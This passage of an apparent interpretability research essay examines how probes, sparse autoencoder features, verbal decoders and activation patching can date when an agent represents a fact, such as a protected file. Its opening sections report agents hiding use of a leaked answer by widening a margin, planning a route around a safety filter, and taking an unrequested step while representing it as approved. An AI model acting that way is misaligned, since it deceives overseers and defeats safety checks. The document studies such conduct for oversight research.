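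The case of the leaked answer gives the best date. No concerning feature was active when the agent wrote a database query that was too broad. When the result came back with the answer in it, the features for cheating became strongly active. The agent used the number and widened its stated margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. This order fits an accident followed by concealment. The lead time was short at best. The agent soon wrote that it now had the data and reasoned about how to make the margin look plausible, so someone reading the transcript would have reached much the same date.

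Anthropic took the lack of active features during the query as a sign that the exposure was accidental. When no feature for a grader appeared in the deleted-test case, it suspected that the sparse autoencoder had failed to learn one. Both judgements may be right, but because the method is known to miss features, their absence alone can't show that an agent acted innocently. The evidence about the grader is also less striking because a decoder could have inferred concern about grading from the agent's instructions, which stated that most of its reward came from making the tests pass.

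In another incident, the two readers' results seemed to conflict over whether the agent saw its plan as wrong. A safety filter had stopped the agent from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script, so the agent planned a way round the filter. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active as it wrote the plan. The verbalizer's descriptions from the moment of the block presented the workaround as legitimate, with phrases such as "deferring the flag to the user is the right call". Anthropic reconciles these results by concluding that the agent represented that it was getting round a check but didn't consider this wrong. The readings also came from different points, so the agent's view may have changed in between.

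Later in 2026, Anthropic automated the reading. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a Claude-based agent that used a natural language autoencoder to find places where the activations and the words differed in transcripts that monitoring had flagged. In one group of findings, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, although the readings suggested it had already decided. In another, it took a consequential step that the user hadn't requested while representing the user as having approved it. If the agent in the invented run had done the same, it could have registered the protection at step 9 and still believed at step 18 that it had permission.

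Anthropic concluded that none of these patterns indicated significant misalignment. The card's two worked examples come from other groups, so it doesn't identify the token at which the model supposedly decided on the harmful action. The investigator was also looking for mismatches in transcripts chosen because they were concerning, so the findings are useful as leads but can't be used to estimate how often a decision comes before the reasoning.

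### When several readers agree

Suppose the probe, a feature and a verbal decoder all date the knowledge to step 9. If each gave a false date in 10% of runs and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong in only one run in a thousand. But they read the same activations. If all three respond to the agent having just reopened the notice, they could be wrong in the same 10% of runs, and the feature and decoder would add no evidence to the probe's.

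These methods often share labels as well. Wilhelm and colleagues' classifier takes features as input, but a person still decided what counted as a hack by choosing the training data. At Anthropic, Claude models helped to sort the transcripts that features had flagged and to search the verbalizer's descriptions, so a bias in how those models interpret text could affect both methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between features and descriptions. But both methods are trained to reconstruct activations, which carry a lot of information about the text, so they could agree on the text's theme and both be wrong about what the model intends to do.

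Selecting cases afterwards because two methods agree makes the agreement look more convincing. In its tests of whether Mythos Preview recognised evaluations, Anthropic found that a probe was noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer, then presented four examples that both had flagged. Two unrelated methods that each flag 5% of turns will both flag about 25 in every 10,000 turns by chance.

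An investigator can make agreement between readers more informative by applying each one to two runs that differ only in whether the notice protects `release.yaml`. A reader that responds only to a stern notice or to the file's name will give both runs the same reading. If every reader distinguishes the runs from step 9 onward, that is good evidence that the activations distinguish the two notices by then, in a form that several kinds of reader can detect. Forcing a copy of the run to answer adds a different kind of evidence, because the model itself has to use the information.

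When readers give different dates, the investigator shouldn't average them or take a vote. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* showed that verbal methods can miss what a linear probe finds, so a failure to detect something with one reader doesn't invalidate a sound detection with another. If the decoder separates the matched runs at step 7 and the probe does so only at step 9, the protection was decodable by step 7, provided the investigator allowed for the number of readers, layers and tokens tried.

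## Can interventions show when a represented fact begins to matter?

A probe, a sparse autoencoder feature and a verbal decoder may all distinguish the two versions of the notice from step 9 onward, and the agent may still not use that information. To find out whether it does, an investigator has to edit the activations and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. The edit can remove the fact, swap in the state from a run where the fact was different, or push the activation along a chosen direction. Repeating an edit at successive steps could then show when the fact starts to influence the overwrite.

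### Removing a fact

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties from BERT's activations in four steps.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Delete the part of each activation that the classifier relies on. For a single direction $u$ of length 1, this gives $h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until none beats guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point.
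4. Pass the edited activations through the rest of the model and compare its output with the original.

Deleting any directions from an activation can do damage, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows how often BERT could still identify the words of a sentence from its last-layer activations.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words right before | After deletion | After random deletion |
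|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT's output depended on part-of-speech information. Deleting information about phrase boundaries did not hurt the output, even though a probe could read the boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing. The deletion for grammatical relations removed 738 of the 768 directions, and removing almost any 738 would have ruined the output. Across six properties, probe accuracy didn't correlate with how much deleting the property hurt the output.

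A deletion may have no effect because the model recovers the deleted information. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6–13 points less accurate, so the model had largely recovered it. An agent can recover a fact more easily, because it can attend to the notice again. If deleting the agent's representation of the protection at step 9 leaves the overwrite rate unchanged, the agent may not use the fact, or it may have read the notice again at step 10.

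A deletion that has an effect can also be misleading, because the classifiers may rely on something that merely accompanies the property. For example, removing the information that something is protected might also remove the information that the notice is stern.

### Swapping states between two runs

Activation swapping, usually called activation patching, changes only what differs between two runs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, runs the Colosseum prompt with some of its activations replaced by the saved ones, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris.

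For the protected file, let $x$ be a measure of the action, such as the overwrite rate. The recovered fraction shows how far a swap moves the "free to edit" run towards the "protected" one:

$$R = \frac{x_{\text{swapped}} - x_{\text{free}}}{x_{\text{protected}} - x_{\text{free}}}$$

Inserting the protected state into the free run tests whether that state is sufficient to hold the agent back, and inserting the free state into the protected run tests whether the protected state is necessary. The two tests can give different results when both the notice and a later copy of it signal protection. If either signal is enough to hold the agent back, adding a protected copy to the free run will stop the overwrite, but removing the copy from the protected run will change nothing, because the notice is still there. If the agent needs both signals, adding the copy to the free run will not stop the overwrite,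 but removing it from the protected run will let the overwrite happen.

Other parts of the model can also take over when a swap disrupts the part that normally does the job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so a swap can change the output only slightly even when the disrupted part normally has a large effect.

### Why a perfect probe can be a poor place to push

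Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the model's activations, as in the experiments that pushed models towards or away from calling a tool. A change in behaviour shows that the rest of the model can respond to that direction. If nothing changes, the direction may be the wrong one, even if it comes from a very accurate probe.

A made-up activation with two entries shows why. Let $f$ be 1 if the file is protected and 0 if not, and let $n$ be unrelated variation:

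$$h = (f + n,\; n/10), \qquad w = (1,\; -10), \qquad w \cdot h = f$$

The probe $w$ reads the fact perfectly by using the second entry to cancel the noise in the first. Suppose later layers read only the first entry. In a matched pair, $n$ is the same in both runs, so they differ by $(1, 0)$. Swapping only the part of this difference that lies along $w$ changes the first entry by $1/101$, so the swap recovers about 1% of the effect even though the probe is perfect.

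Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, found something similar when they asked Qwen3-8B whether a file was locked. A logistic probe decoded the answer with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99, but swapping along its direction recovered at most 2% of the effect. Swapping along the average difference between paired runs recovered about as much as swapping the whole activation. They also added probe directions in 36 combinations of file, layer, strength and probe. None passed their test, which required a direction to shift the answer about one file more than 24 random directions did, and to shift the answers about other files less than half as much. An investigator should therefore steer along the average difference between paired runs before concluding that the agent ignores a fact.

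### A belief that moved one answer but not another

Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026), in *CARD*, steered one kind of representation and measured the effect on a different kind of answer. They showed four vision-language models a grid world in which an agent holds a lever to keep a gate open for a traveller. The models answered whether the agent had seen the traveller cross, whether it knew the traveller had crossed, and whether it should now release the lever. The table shows how often, across 144 scenarios, a model's answer differed between steering one way along the belief direction and steering the opposite way.

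| Model | Saw the crossing? | Knows it happened? | Release the lever? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 15% | 29% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 | 33% | 30% | 5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 41% | 40% | 0% |
| InternVL2.5 | 32% | 30% | 6% |

They call this a routing failure, meaning the models represent the belief but don't use it to choose an action. Removing the belief direction gave the same pattern, and none of 12 prompts made the models' choices depend reliably on what the agent had seen.

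But steering along the action direction, which should have been the edit most likely to change the action answer, never changed it in any of the four models. Before any steering, all four advised this agent to keep holding the lever in every condition. That answer may have been so much more probable than the alternative that few edits of this size could reverse it. Measuring the probability of each answer, rather than only recording which one the model gave, would show whether the belief had a smaller influence. The experiment shows that the belief edit changed the belief answers, but not whether the belief had no influence on the action answer or was outweighed by other influences.

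### A triage probe and four attempts to correct the model

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap between what a probe can detect and what a model does. They gave language models 400 patient messages, 144 of which physicians had judged to contain a hazard that needed action. Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65 of these 144 (45%), while a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers describe the 53-point difference between these two figures as a gap between what the model knows and what it does.

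They then tried four interventions, including one on Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts. The table shows the main result of each.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Set 20 hazard concepts to zero (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Amplify 20 sparse autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
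| Add a direction at layer 22 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Add a direction at layer 23 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Intervening on the chosen concepts did no better than setting random ones to zero, which corrected 26 of Steerling's misses and lost 29 of its detections. The best intervention left 76% of Qwen's misses uncorrected. Basu and colleagues conclude that current methods can't reliably turn a model's internal knowledge into correct output.

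The probe may owe part of its score to where the messages came from. A physician wrote half of them for the study, and the other half were real messages from patients' records. The written half contained 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 harmless messages. Suppose a scorer detects only the source, giving every written message 1 and every real one 0. It ranks a hazard above a harmless message when the hazard is written and the harmless message is real, and it ties when both have the same source:

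$$\frac{132}{144}\cdot\frac{188}{256} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{132}{144}\cdot\frac{68}{256} + \frac{12}{144}\cdot\frac{188}{256}\right) \approx 0.83$$

This scorer would reach 0.83 without any information about medicine. The paper splits the models' answers by source but gives the probe's AUROC only for all 400 messages together.

The source of the messages can't explain all of the probe's performance, though. There are $144 \times 256 = 36{,}864$ pairs of a hazard and a harmless message, and an AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe ranked about 680 of them wrongly. Even if all 680 were among the $132 \times 68 = 8{,}976$ pairs within the written half, the AUROC there would still be about 0.92. The bound is much weaker for the real messages, which include only $12 \times 188 = 2{,}256$ pairs, so the AUROC among them could be as low as 0.70.

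Even a score of 0.92 within one source wouldn't establish that the model had recognised the hazards. The probe read an average over all the tokens of a message, and it already scored 0.964 on the first layer, where it may have been responding mostly to words such as the names of drugs and symptoms. The study didn't compare the probe with a text classifier.

The 45% is also uncertain. It came from a keyword search for answers that flagged a hazard, which failed to detect phrasings such as advice to contact the patient's provider. A refined search raised the figure to 73%, reclassifying about half of the answers initially counted as misses.

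The failed interventions are weak evidence about whether Qwen uses the information the probe decodes, because none of them edited the probe's direction. The directions at layers 22 and 23 came from the difference between detected and missed hazards. In the sparse autoencoder test, amplifying random features changed nothing either, so there is no evidence that this edit could have changed any answer. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, but an ineffective edit would give the same result.

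### Effects that the unedited model lacks

A successful edit can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how swapping along one direction can change the output through a part of the activation that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose one entry records that the file is protected but doesn't affect the output, while a second entry is always 0 but would stop the overwrite if it rose. The protected run has the state $(1, 0)$ and the free run has $(0, 0)$. Swapping the protected run's value along the diagonal into the free run changes $(0, 0)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$. The overwrite stops because the second entry rose, although that entry plays no part in either original run.

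*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that editing a model's activations often pushes them outside the range the model normally produces. Some of these shifts are harmless, but others switch on pathways that ordinary inputs never use.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models to see how often edits would use them. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and they could be switched off to check which results depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", Liu and Chen trained a direction so that swapping it would produce the desired answer. For the three kinds of pathway that were easiest to detect, 81–100% of the successful swaps got most of their effect from the planted pathway. Checking whether the edited activation lay close to natural ones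 didn't expose these cases.

The results for unmodified models were less concerning. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on individual units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for one grammar task, but only with directions that the researchers had kept out of the most natural part of the activation. The check can also miss unusual combinations of values that are each normal. For a dating study, copying whole activations from a real run is safer than searching for a direction that produces the expected result.

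### Dating the protected file by swapping

These precautions lead to the following design.

1. Build a matched pair of runs, giving the two versions of the notice at step 6 the same number of tokens.
2. Give both runs the same neutral text for steps 7 to 17, without the remark at step 14 and the script at step 16, which would give away the fact or the choice in words.
3. Let the agent write step 18 many times in each run, to check that it acts on the fact at all. If it doesn't, there is no date to find.
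4. In the free run, replace the activations of every token in steps 7 to $t$, at every layer, with those from the protected run.
5. Recompute everything after step $t$ and let the agent write step 18 again.
6. Increase $t$ until the overwrite rate clearly falls.

The swap must leave out step 6. Replacing the notice's own activations amounts to changing its text, so including that step would give a date of step 6 whenever the fact mattered at all.

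Here are invented results, with 200 attempts for each row.

| Steps taken from the protected run | Overwrites | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0 |
| 7–9 | 89% | 0.03 |
| 7–11 | 88% | 0.05 |
| 7–12 | 70% | 0.50 |
| 7–17 | 58% | 0.80 |
| All, including the notice | 50% | 1 |

Chance alone would typically move a rate of 90% by about two points, so the first clear fall comes at step 12, three steps after the probe's onset. By then the agent has carried the protection forward in a form that later affects its choice. The last fifth of the effect comes from the notice itself, which the agent can still read at step 18.

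The main difficulty is that the model holds copies of the fact at many tokens. It caches results for every earlier token, and attention reads from this cache whenever the model writes a new one. If the investigator swapped only the last token of step 12, hundreds of other tokens would still carry the "free to edit" version. Swapping steps 7 to 12 but keeping the old cache for steps 13 to 17 would also leave copies of that version in place.

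The notice also contains a copy of the fact, which the agent can reread. In the swapped run, it is as if the notice said "protected" during steps 7 to $t$ and then changed to "free to edit". An agent that consults the notice only when it writes the command would follow the new version, and the overwrite rate would stay at 90% in every row but the last. The fact would then begin to matter only at step 18, even if the probe detected it at step 9. Combining a "protected" notice with later steps from the free run shows how well the agent does by rereading alone.

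This mixture is also unnatural because the agent's earlier state contradicts the notice, so the agent might hold back out of confusion. To check, the investigator can take steps 7 to $t$ from a run whose notice protects `build.yaml` instead. That creates a similar contradiction but gives the agent no reason to spare `release.yaml`.

Researchers have tried parts of this design. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) swapped activations between correct and hallucinated answers to the same prompt, over the first one to four generated tokens. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) edited the steps of lookups that chain several facts. Once the model's continuation had used a step, editing that step's later layers no longer changed the outcome. A late edit can therefore fail to show that a fact mattered, because the model has already used it.

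### Locked files in a small agent

The experiments by Mouseli and Moayedi come closest to the protected-file case. Their agent had to move unlocked log files to an archive and leave locked ones alone. Mouseli and Moayedi built pairs of runs that differed in one token, which marked a certain file as locked or unlocked, and made the agent act without reasoning. They then swapped activations at one layer and one group of tokens at a time. The table shows the largest recovered fractions.

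| Model | Action, through the rest of the history | Answer to "Is it locked?", through the rest of the history | The same answer, through the question's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.75 |

"The rest of the history" excludes the token that stated the fact, so the action relied heavily on copies of the fact elsewhere in the run. Later mentions of the file's name carried more of the effect than mentions of other files. When the researchers asked about the lock, the effect on the answer came mostly through the question's tokens. A correct forced answer at step 13 may therefore rely on different copies from the command at step 18, and the two could have different dates.

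These fractions measure changes in the log-probability of a command, which may be too small to change the command itself. The researchers also grouped tokens by content, not by step, so the results don't show when the fact begins to matter.

Swaps can also show that a represented value affects the action even when that value is out of date. In some runs, a background job switched the lock after the agent had read its value, and announced the switch without giving the new value. Among pairs where both the action and the answer still followed the old value, swapping the rest of the history recovered 0.81 of the difference in the action for Qwen3-8B and 0.86 for Qwen3.5-9B.

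Giving the model the correct value didn't guarantee a safe action either. When a table of every file's lock appeared just before the command, Qwen3-8B answered every question about the locks correctly. But 32% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one, compared with 49% without the table and 6% when it reasoned first. Repeating the notice before step 18 might also fail to prevent the overwrite, even if the agent could report the protection correctly.

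When the agent did reason, its written reasoning affected its move more than the history did. Mouseli and Moayedi gave Qwen3-8B a history in which the file was locked, together with reasoning it had written for the unlocked version. It moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, almost as often as when the file was unlocked. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the history changed the move in at most two pairs. So an investigator who swaps activations at step 12 but keeps the agent's original reasoning at step 18 would probably find no effect, even if the protection had shaped that reasoning. To detect such an effect, the investigator has to have the agent write its reasoning again after every swap.
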